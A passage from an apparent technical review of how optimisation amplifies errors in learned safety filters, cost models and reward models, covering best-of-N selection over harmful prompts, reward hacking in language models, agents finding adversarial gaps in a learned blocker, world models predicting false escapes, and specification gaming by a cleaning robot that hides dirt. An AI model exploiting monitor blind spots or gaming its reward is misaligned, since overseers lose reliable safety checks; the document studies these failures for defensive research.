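To measure the effect with real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. They used another 179 prompts for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, generated 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, filtered out responses with a safety score below 0.95. A reward model called Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project on constrained training of language models, ranked the remaining responses. A separate classifier from the HarmBench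 project then classified the top-ranked response as safe or unsafe.

The share of unsafe responses rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With 256 candidates, an unsafe response won in 1.6% of cases because no safe response passed the filter, and in 11.7% because it outscored the safe ones that did. The growth of the second figure is weak evidence of amplification, because it must be zero when there is only one candidate, and choosing at random from a larger pool would also move cases from the first category to the second. The better evidence is that Beaver's choices became unsafe more often than random choices from the same accepted responses, and that this difference widened as the number of candidates grew.

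Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same. The rate at 256 candidates was 6.8%, below the starting level. The share of cases without a safe alternative stayed at 1.6%, but unsafe responses outscored safe ones in only 5.3% of cases. Beaver gave more of its highest scores to unsafe accepted responses than Skywork did.

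Unsafe outputs rose in one system and fell in the other, even though both used the same filter, which made the same mistakes on the same responses. A safety test of the filter alone therefore cannot show how safe the combined system will be, and engineers who later change the reward model need to retest the combined system. The result also counts against any claim that more search always makes a filtered system less safe. But it may not hold beyond the range tested, because the order of the tails could change again at scores that 256 candidates rarely reach.

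The difference may come from what each reward model learned to reward, though the experiment did not test this. Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm, so a reward model trained only on helpfulness may give a high score to a detailed answer to a harmful request. A reward model that also penalizes harm to some degree acts as a second filter alongside the cost classifier.

When ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, replaced Llama Guard, and Beaver was again the reward model, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. This increase is smaller, and the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so Wachi and colleagues treat the result only as qualitative support. The HarmBench judge is also a learned classifier with blind spots. It will have labeled some harmless responses unsafe and missed harmful ones wherever its errors coincide with Llama Guard's. As a further check, GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose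 model, scored the responses for helpfulness and safety together. With Beaver as the reward model, these scores fell as N grew, while Beaver's own scores rose.

### Limiting the distance from a reference policy

A common safeguard keeps the optimised policy close to a reference policy, usually the model before optimisation. Designers measure the distance with a divergence, a number that is zero when two policies give every output the same probability and grows as they differ more. They then either subtract a multiple of this number from the training objective or limit how large it can get.

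Wachi and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence. Let ρ(y) be the probability of output y when the model generates normally and the program picks at random among the accepted outputs. For a policy π that also returns only accepted outputs, define the coverage coefficient:

C = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y)

The divergence is C − 1. C is the average, over the outputs of π, of how many times more likely each has become than it was under ρ. If π equals ρ, C is 1. They prove that the probability of returning an unsafe output differs from the contamination level κ by a limited amount:

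|Pr_π(B) − κ| ≤ √[(C − 1) κ (1 − κ)]

With κ at 2.5%, as in the toy problem, the probability of hacking is at most 18% when C is 2 and 34% when C is 5. The bound reaches 100% when C is 40. It cannot be tightened at that value, because a policy that returns only unsafe accepted outputs, in their usual proportions, has C = 1/κ = 40.

The formula does not include N, so the guarantee for a policy with a fixed C holds however many candidates the program draws. But C is not fixed for best-of-N. If all scores differ, it is roughly half the number of accepted candidates, so the bound soon becomes useless as the search grows.

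Wachi and colleagues therefore propose constrained pessimistic sampling. The program first clips the learned rewards to a fixed range, so that no single score can dominate. It then gives each accepted candidate a weight:

weight = max(0, (r − λ)/β)

Here r is the clipped reward, and the program sets λ (not the Lagrange multiplier) so that the weights average 1. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. A large β keeps the weights nearly equal, and a small β makes the selection approach best-of-N. The coefficient C is at most 1 + (width of the reward range)/β.

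In the toy problem, with rewards clipped to the range 0 to 4 and β at 1, this limit on C is 5. The theory permits a hacking rate of 34%, but the observed rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, with a true reward near 0.79. When Wachi and colleagues lowered β to 0.02, the rate at 8,192 candidates rose to 15.2%.

Limiting divergence controls amplification but does not reduce contamination. Even a policy with C equal to 1 returns unsafe outputs at rate κ, because the reference distribution already contains them at that rate. Lowering κ requires a better filter, because a divergence measures only how far probabilities have moved, not which accepted outputs are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues bound κ by the classifier's mean squared error, divided by b² and by the share of outputs it accepts, but this error has to be measured on the model's own outputs, which normally have no labels.

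Staying close to the reference can also make responses less safe. With Skywork and 256 candidates, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses in 8.7% of cases, against 6.8% for plain best-of-N. Safe responses were more common among the candidates Skywork scored highest, and pessimistic sampling lost part of that benefit by staying close to the reference.

Many training methods instead limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that KL divergence alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability. A policy can move far in directions where the evaluator is accurate, or move slightly and land on a nearby error. The toy problem shows the second case. Moving every output into the unsafe 2.5% gives a KL divergence of log 40, or about 3.7.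 Best-of-N with 256 accepted candidates has a KL divergence of at most 4.5, by a formula Wahi quotes. A KL limit that allowed a moderate search would therefore also allow complete hacking.

### Policies trained against a learned cost

The best-of-N theorems assume independent draws from a fixed model. They cover an agent that generates several complete trajectories and selects one, but not tree search or other methods that use earlier scores to steer later candidates. Wachi and colleagues expect such methods to amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but their results don't establish this. Reinforcement learning departs further from these assumptions because it changes the model itself. An unsafe trajectory too rare to appear among 8,192 samples can become common after many small updates.

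Most of the evidence on optimising against learned models concerns rewards. Wahi cites 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which language models overoptimised a learned proxy, scoring ever higher on a learned reward while an independent measure of quality eventually declined. Wahi points out that a constant error does not cause this, because a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks every output correctly. A constant error in a learned cost does matter, because training compares the cost with a fixed budget.

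In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe an early experiment with a learned safety classifier in reinforcement learning. They trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner. For 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent play and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate those decisions. The researchers set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, accepting some false alarms, and the Blocker replaced the person once it did well on held-out data. The agent also received a penalty whenever it proposed a blocked action.

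In Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were simple to recognise, none occurred after the Blocker took over. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had learned to seek out the catastrophe. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but an agent that trained for 100 million frames at the lower rate would still die 10,000 times. Saunders and colleagues report that the Blocker failed on adversarial examples that the agent found. This is consistent with exploitation, because the agent was not penalised for catastrophic actions that the Blocker missed. The Blocker was a small image network by present standards, so the size of its failure is weak evidence about current classifiers.

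*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports a more recent comparison on Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, with five random seeds per method. All the agents used Lagrangian training, but their costs came from different sources. One agent had the true cost function, and a second used RLSF's binary classifier. A third, PPO-BT, used the standard method of learning from preferences, in which people say which of two trajectories they consider safer and also mark each one safe or unsafe. The table gives the average true cost per episode, with the return in brackets.

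| Task (budget) | True cost function | RLSF classifier | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 (23.5) | 8.2 (5.8) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Push (35) | 36.2 (4.8) | 20.1 (1.1) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Button (40) | 38.3 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 50.8 (9.0) |

PPO-BT converged to policies that satisfied the learned constraint but exceeded the true budget by 20 to 35%. Li, Ruan and Geng, who ran the comparison, attribute this to the shape of the cost distribution. The preference model calculates the probability that people prefer one trajectory to another from the difference in their costs. This trains it to rank trajectories but does little to make its estimates of large costs accurate. Suppose 90 episodes in 100 cost 10 and the other ten cost 200, because one collision leads to more. The average is 29, above a budget of 20. A model that estimates the bad episodes at 40 ranks every episode correctly and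 puts each on the correct side of the budget, yet its estimated average is only 13. Their remedy trains the model to place unsafe trajectories well above the threshold, and it reduced the true costs to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5.

This is clear evidence that a policy can meet a learned constraint while violating the real one, but weaker evidence of exploitation. The misjudged tails could explain the result without any selection, since the same model would also underestimate the average cost of a policy chosen at random. PPO-BT's returns were close to those of the agent with the true cost function, so the extra harm brought little or no extra reward. The experiment also did not test progressively stronger optimisation against a fixed cost model, which would separate the two explanations.

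The RLSF agent stayed far below budget and earned low returns. Li, Ruan and Geng suggest that its classifier overestimated cost, which matches the bias that Chirra and colleagues derived. But Chirra and colleagues report near-optimal performance in their experiments, so the low returns may be partly due to segment length or tuning. In these tasks, the bias toward overestimating cost outweighed any gain the policy got from unfamiliar states.

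### Capping a learned measure of hacking

Designers who know that a learned reward has flaws can try to learn a measure of the exploitation itself and constrain that measure. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models after preference training. It first trains a network to distinguish the trained model's responses from the original model's, and uses the network's score as a reconstruction of the reward that the training instilled. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many separate features, then splits this score into a sum of contributions from those features.

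To find the suspicious features, Beigi and colleagues collect about 100 to 500 responses that scored well through known tricks, such as padding an answer to make it longer. They flag each feature whose average contribution on these responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. The flagged contributions add up to a hacking score, R_hack, and the rest form a clean reward, R_clean. One of their four repair methods then solves:

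maximise the average of R_clean subject to average R_hack ≤ ε

A multiplier enforces the limit ε on R_hack, the measured cost. The limit is typically 10 to 20% of the original model's average R_hack. The multiplier can guarantee only that R_hack stays below ε, although Beigi and colleagues write that it guarantees hacking below ε at convergence. Hacking through an unflagged feature adds nothing to R_hack and counts towards R_clean, which training increases.

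The hacking score separates known examples well but imperfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 in three test settings. The normal response therefore scored higher in about 9% to 14% of pairs. Where hacked and normal scores overlap, a policy could lower its score while continuing to hack.

Outside measures suggest that the constrained method still removed a good deal of real hacking. The gap between the flawed reward and a trusted reference reward fell from 1.86 to 0.45, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly from 89.8% to 90.9%. All these tests concern the same sorts of hacking as the labelled examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing such examples limits the method against unanticipated hacking.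 One could test the cap itself by leaving one known trick out of the labelled examples and checking whether training against R_hack makes that trick more common.

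## Errors in learned safety filters, shields and barrier functions

A cost model influences an agent through training, whereas a safety filter can override the agent's actions while it is running. The filter may therefore be the last defence against a policy that exploits a flawed cost function, but filters for complex robots usually rely on learned parts too. A filter can fail to prevent harm if it mispredicts the result of an action, underestimates how dangerous that result is, or substitutes an action that is itself unsafe.

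### How a filter checks an action

In each cycle, the policy proposes an action. The filter predicts the state z′ that would follow and computes its safety value, V(z′). If V(z′) is above a small threshold δ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, a fallback policy that has learned only to avoid failure chooses the action.

The safety value has to cover more than the next step. A car that is moving too fast to stop before a wall has not hit anything yet, but by then no filter can help it. Many filters therefore use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, which defines the value as:

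V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

Here ℓ(z) measures how far the state is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The maximum is over all available actions. V(z) is the closest the system will come to failure if it takes the safest action at every step. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, and a positive one means that the system can still avoid it.

"Shield" usually means a filter that blocks actions from a finite list when they would break a formal rule. Barrier functions similarly restrict continuous actions, such as speeds and steering angles.

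### What a barrier function proves

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. A control barrier function B assigns a number to every state, which is zero or more inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Every state x must also have an available action for which:

dB/dt + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0

dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under that action, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. B may fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is near zero, and at zero it may not fall at all.

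Suppose a robot controls its own velocity and must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Let B be its distance from the wall minus 0.5, and let γ(B) equal B. At 2.5 metres the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second, at 1 metre the limit is 0.5, and at 0.5 metres it is zero. If the policy commands 3 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter outputs 0.5, the nearest permitted velocity. Finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem, which a computer can solve about 1,000 times a second for many systems.

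The certificate proves that a system which starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition will never leave the set. This holds for any policy and any reward, so optimisation cannot drive the system out while the certificate's premises are true. But the premises are demanding. Every state in the safe set must have some action that keeps the system inside. The set therefore cannot include every collision-free state, because in some of them a car is already moving too fast to stop in time. The barrier function B must also satisfy the condition throughout the set, and the filter needs the exact state and a correct model of how actions change it.

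Learning weakens all of these premises. A neural network learns to satisfy the condition at sampled states, but the condition may fail between them. Estimates of the state and its dynamics can also be wrong. If the robot in the example overestimates its distance from the wall by 0.3 metres, the filter will let it approach to 0.2 metres. If a slope missing from the model pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.2 metres per second, the robot will come to rest 0.3 metres away. Either error might go unnoticed if the policy has no incentive to approach the wall, but a policy that earns reward there will expose it, because the filter lets the robot go right up to the edge of the region that B marks as safe.

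### Barrier functions with a tolerance for error

One response is to calculate how much error the proof allows. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, do this for a function Q(x,u) that scores a state x and an action u together, so the filter does not have to predict the next state. They reverse the usual sign convention, so values of zero or less mean safe.

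The method learns from an expert controller that is safe from at least some starting states. Besides Q, it learns a function q(x) that scores states alone. Without errors, two conditions would hold. The expert's action would score at most β times q(x), where β is a constant between 0 and 1, and the next state would score no more than Q(x,u). The theorem allows each condition to fail by up to ε. States with q(x) ≤ 2ε/(1 − β) then form the safe set, and the filter accepts an action if:

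Q(x,u) ≤ ε(1 + β)/(1 − β)

The proof first shows that the filter always has at least one action to accept, because from any state in the safe set the expert's action scores at most 2βε/(1 − β) + ε, which equals the filter's limit. It then shows that the system stays in the set, because any accepted action leads to a state that scores at most ε(1 + β)/(1 − β) + ε, which equals 2ε/(1 − β).

The method loosens the filter's threshold because, with a threshold of zero, learning errors could leave the filter with no acceptable action. To compensate for the looser threshold, the method tightens the constraint on states by 2ε/(1 − β) during training.

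In a simulation of a car among four obstacles, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, which requires a tightening of 0.18. He and colleagues used 0.2, which, among other things, narrowed the permitted speeds from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8. If β were 0.9, the same error would require a tightening of 1.7, which no speed could satisfy.

The guarantee depends on the error staying below ε for every state in the safe set and every action. He and colleagues checked the inequalities at all their training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sampling error, to infer with high confidence that they hold elsewhere. But sampling can establish only that violations are rare, and an optimised policy may often visit the states where they occur. Hoeffding's inequality in its standard form also requires independent samples not used in training.

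He and colleagues also describe a version that learns Q by reinforcement learning, without an expert. It has no such guarantee, because its learning error could grow without limit and its β is 1, which makes the formulas above infinite.

### When the world model predicts a false escape

The state of a robot that works from camera images is hard to write down, so a latent safety filter learns a world model. This is a network that compresses the images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how actions change it. A classifier identifies which latent states are failures, and the filter learns V entirely from trajectories that the world model generates.

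*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically. Under the formula for V, this can happen before any task policy is involved. Suppose a car is so close to an obstacle that every action leads to a crash, and the correct value after each one is −0.3. If the model wrongly predicts that one action leads to open road, with a value of 0.5, the maximum over actions is 0.5. The present state then also gets a positive value, and so may the states leading up to it. The fallback policy learns to choose the mispredicted action because it appears safest.

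*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows such an error with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them, a rectangle. When the researchers gave the model actions that drove the car into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would jump back out to a safe position. A filter that relies on this prediction gives the actions a high safety value and approves them.

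Generative models often turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking outputs, so checking whether the predicted state looks familiar will miss this kind of error. Seo and colleagues instead measure uncertainty about the transition. They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the present state and the action, with each prediction expressed as a bell curve. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the separate ones. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the outcome is random but well understood, and u is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, u is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover this transition.

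The UNISafe filter counts any transition with u above a threshold as a failure. The calculation of V includes this rule, so the filter also avoids states that would inevitably lead to an unfamiliar transition.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets an uncertainty threshold from held-out trajectories. For each trajectory, it finds the uncertainty level that only a small, fixed share of the steps exceeds. With 99 trajectories and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold on all but that small share of its steps.

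The method does not depend on the shape of the distribution, but the new trajectory must be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. In practice, this means they all come from the same source under the same conditions. A policy that changes in response to the filter will probably break this assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms. The calibration set contains familiar transitions, so it can show how often the filter will wrongly flag such transitions, but it does not bound how many dangerous transitions will fall below the threshold.

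In a version of the car simulation with no failures in the training data, the calibrated filter identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter identified only 43% of unsafe states. A filter that judged only whether the predicted state looked familiar identified 56%.

They then tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 starting positions.

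| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Timeout | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| No uncertainty estimate | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the filter that ignored uncertainty, but the arm still toppled the stack in a fifth of the runs. The filter that also reacted to harmless randomness failed slightly less often, mainly because it kept the arm from finishing the task. The filter trained only on successes did little better than the one that ignored uncertainty. It resembles the method of Castañeda and colleagues, which learns a barrier function from safe demonstrations and treats unfamiliar states as unsafe.

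On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter that did not account for uncertainty. A recording cannot adapt to a filter, so this tests robustness to clumsy actions, not to actions optimised against the filter. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system.

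### Adapting to measured prediction error

An ensemble detects errors only when its members disagree. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) constructs a case in which they agree and are all wrong. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks in the ensemble had all been trained on data without such a zone, so their predictions stayed close together, and UNISafe's uncertainty remained below its threshold until the car crashed. Another filter, which compares the value function with its own training target, also reacted too late, because both came from the same wrong world model.

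Their alternative measures the world model's prediction error directly. After each step, the filter computes this error as the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one inferred from the new camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius q around its next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius instead of the value at the predicted point. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost as it would without this adjustment.

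Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It tracks a tolerated rate of misses, α_t, where a miss is a step on which the error exceeds the radius:

α_t+1 = α_t + λ(α − miss)

The term "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. A lower α_t makes the radius larger. The changes balance when one step in five is a miss, whatever process generates the errors.

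A second limit, which Cao and Bansal calibrate on held-out trajectories, stops the radius from growing so large that the filter considers impossible states. Their theorem covers both parts together. With the simulation's settings, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/N of an episode's N steps, or 47% of steps when N is 100. This guarantee is loose, and it limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often accidents happen. A single such error can cause an accident if it occurs at the wrong moment. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set. Cao and Bansal note that the filter itself can break this assumption if the calibration set contains no recovery manoeuvres.

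The method did better in experiments than the theorem would suggest. A simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the method had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. Cao and Bansal then disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its camera images. The method had the highest success rate under these disturbances. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing.

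In another test, a real robot arm replayed recorded movements to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out, both the new method and UNISafe rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. With delayed images, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new method. The new method took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

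The filter reacts only after an error appears, so the first bad prediction can still cause harm. Cao and Bansal do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

### Detecting danger and ranking actions

Some filters choose among several proposed actions instead of accepting or rejecting one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studied such a filter for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies are partly random, so a program can sample 16 candidate movements at each decision.

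The filter first simulates the movement the policy would have made on its own. If the simulation shows a violation, such as moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, the filter simulates the other 15 candidate movements and selects the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions that lift the arm.

Bolla first gave the filter an exact copy of the simulator, so its predictions were perfect. The share of episodes without a violation rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. For the π0.5 policy on the LIBERO-10 benchmark, it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. The 30.8-point gain is the least certain, because it comes from 107 pairs of episodes on three tasks, and one task accounts for most of the gain.

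Bolla also trained six critics on the simulator's labels for 46,202 decisions. Five received the candidate movement as input. Across all decisions, they scored an unsafe candidate as more dangerous than a safe one about four times in five (an AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864). The sixth critic received only the state, so it had to give all 16 candidates the same score, yet it also reached 0.864. The critics had mostly learned which situations were dangerous. When Bolla compared safe and unsafe candidates within the same decision, the first five critics' AUROC fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, where 0.5 is chance. Learned dynamics and video models did no better.

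A filter needs the second ability to separate good from bad options in a dangerous situation. If engineers used one of these critics as the filter and then picked the approved candidate with the highest reward, the choice would depend mostly on reward. Bolla's filter does not use reward, so the experiment shows a weakness that optimisation could exploit but does not measure exploitation. More data might help, since only 1,641 of the training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates.

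Even the simulator lost much of its advantage when its input was slightly wrong. In offline tests on the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark, Bolla shifted the positions of objects by a median of 2.35 millimetres. The filter still detected unsafe movements with an AUROC of 0.95, but when a safe alternative existed, it selected one only 61% of the time, down from 100%. Random selection achieved 28%. In full episodes, a median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10.

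Median error was a poor guide to safety. A learned estimator located bystander objects with a median error of 0.56 millimetres, but its worst errors were much larger. Its errors left 6.5 percentage points less of the gain intact than normally distributed errors with about the same median. In a quarter of decisions, it misplaced the objects so badly that the simulation started with a constraint already violated, which prevented the filter from detecting new violations.

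Fallbacks made the filter less dependent on ranking. For π0.5, a filter that tried only the two lifting motions whenever it predicted a violation came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-Spatial, 43% of decisions with an unsafe first choice had no safe alternative even among 64 candidates, so better ranking alone could not have made them safe. The exact filter takes 5 to 8 seconds when it has to simulate alternatives, which is too slow for use.

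### Policies trained behind a filter

How often a filter's errors matter depends on whether the policy was trained with the filter in place. If engineers add the filter after training, as in test-time shielding for diabetes control, the policy may still encounter situations where the filter is unreliable, but training has not taught it to seek them out. A policy trained with the filter is rewarded for whatever the filter lets through, so training can reinforce unsafe actions that the filter wrongly allows.

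Suppose a delivery robot can take any of three shortcuts, all equally fast and all dangerous to pedestrians. Its safety filter blocks two of them but wrongly approves the third. A policy trained without the filter might use each shortcut on a third of its trips, so a filter added later would block the shortcut on two-thirds of trips. A policy trained with the filter can save time only on the third shortcut, so it learns to take that one on every trip. The filter then never intervenes, and engineers who judge safety by the number of interventions will wrongly conclude that the robot is safe.

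Training behind a filter can also make a policy dependent on it. If the filter replaces a dangerous action with a good one, the policy isn't penalized for proposing the dangerous action again. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained this way may not perform well once the filter is gone. In a navigation task in *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only behind a barrier-function filter did well with the filter and much worse without it. A policy trained with both the filter and a reward term for safety could reach its goal with the filter switched off. Adding the reward term reduces the damage if a filter fails or someone removes it, but it may not prevent exploitation, particularly if the term comes from the same flawed barrier function.

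*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter blocks every unsafe action and restricts the agent as little as possible, a policy trained behind it eventually performs as well as one optimised directly under strict safety constraints. These assumptions rule out regions where the filter fails, so the theorem does not cover what a policy will do when it finds one.

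*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with a learned filter. Two simulated four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the opponent's line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The method, S2C, first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the game policy with the filter in place and keeps using the filter after training.

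The study reports that S2C has low "exploitability", a game theory term for how much a policy can lose to an opponent that plays the best response against it. The term does not refer to exploiting a filter. The strongest opponent in the study's pool beat S2C by a net 11% of games (wins minus losses), compared with 54 to 75% for the other methods. An opponent from outside the pool could beat S2C by more.

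For comparison, Wu, Yang and colleagues added the same filter to policies trained without it. The table shows two of these policies in the symmetric game and in an asymmetric version, where one robot attacks and the other defends. "Safe" is the share of games without a safety violation.

| Policy | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, trained behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
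| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

In the symmetric game, adding a filter after training raised the safe rate by up to 22.4 points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Results were worse in the asymmetric game. There, the filter was added to a policy trained with early termination, which ends a training episode at the first violation. The policy became no safer, and its win rate fell by 22 points. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

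S2C was about as safe as the best policies with a filter added after training in the symmetric game, and safer than all of them in the asymmetric one. If S2C had learned to exploit serious weaknesses in the filter during training, it would probably have been less safe than those policies. But this was a mild test, because violating a safety rule loses the game. That gives the policy a reason to avoid harm even where the filter misses it, which the delivery robot in the example doesn't have. Wu, Yang and colleagues also did not train progressively stronger policies against the same filter to see whether violations increased.

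A real robot with S2C faced a human opponent in ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. It completed its task in 70% of the trials in each role, and avoided violations in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender. The trials are few, but they show that the filter is far from perfect outside the simulator as well.

*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the policy together, so the filter can learn from the states that the changing policy reaches. It also keeps old examples of failures and near-failures, because the filter might otherwise become less accurate on dangers that the policy no longer encounters. The task reward contains no safety term, so the filter is the policy's only protection against mistakes. Training on new states can correct the filter where it is inaccurate only if the harm labels for those states come from a source other than the filter itself. The same is true of counterexample-guided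 training.

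## Harms that the cost function leaves out

A cost function may be exactly right about every harm it counts and still assign zero to a harm that nobody wrote into it. This differs from a classifier's blind spot, where the classifier covers the harm but misses some cases of it. Better data can correct a learned cost model or filter only if somebody can label the harm, and an omitted harm has no label. The omitted harm never enters the cost log, and a better critic, filter or optimiser will not add it.

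The intended cost of a step is h = c + u, where c is the measured cost, u is the omitted harm, and neither is negative. The error E(π) is the expected total of u under policy π. In Safety Gym, hitting the fragile vase adds to u but not to c. The budget does not limit E(π), and training can increase it even when the omitted harm brings no extra reward, if causing that harm lets the agent avoid measured cost.

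### How a partial constraint can move harm

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. Its cost function counts near-collisions with pedestrians but omits damage to gardens. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Reward | Measured harm | Unmeasured harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without a constraint, the robot takes A and does 4 units of harm. If designers cap measured harm at 1, B and C both meet the cap, and the robot takes B because B earns more than C. Measured harm falls from 4 to 1, but total harm rises from 4 to 6.

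Route C would have met the same cap with a total harm of 1, but nothing in the objective favours it. Raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because B has a penalised score of 8 − λ and C has 5 − λ, so B leads by 3 for any value of λ.

The budget in a CMDP limits average cost, so the robot can also mix routes. For a budget d between 1 and 4, the best mix takes route A on a fraction (d − 1)/3 of trips and route B on the rest. Total harm is then 6 − 2(d − 1)/3, so lowering the budget by one unit adds two-thirds of a unit of harm.

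Tightening a partial constraint raises total harm if the omitted harm grows by more than the measured harm falls. Moving from A to B cuts measured harm by 3 units, so total harm rises only if B does more than 3 units of damage to gardens. If B did 2 units of garden damage, total harm would fall from 4 to 3, a drop of 1 unit rather than the 3 recorded in the cost log.

A partial constraint can also reduce harms that its cost function leaves out. A robot that slows down to avoid pedestrians will probably damage fewer gardens. Designers cannot tell from the cost log whether the uncounted harms rose or fell, because the log contains only the measured costs. They need an independent check on total harm before and after they tighten the budget.

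### A cleaning robot with a cheap sensor

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studied a world small enough for its designer to know every way of cheating. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid containing four units of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the robot earns reward when the count rises. The true reward, which the robot never receives, is the number of units it delivers to the bin.

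The robot can raise the count without cleaning by covering the dirt. It can also pick up a unit of dirt and never deliver it, since the cell looks clean as soon as the dirt is gone. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts, one that only covered dirt and one that always delivered it. Their average sensor readings were nearly the same, at 24.0 (the maximum) and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6.

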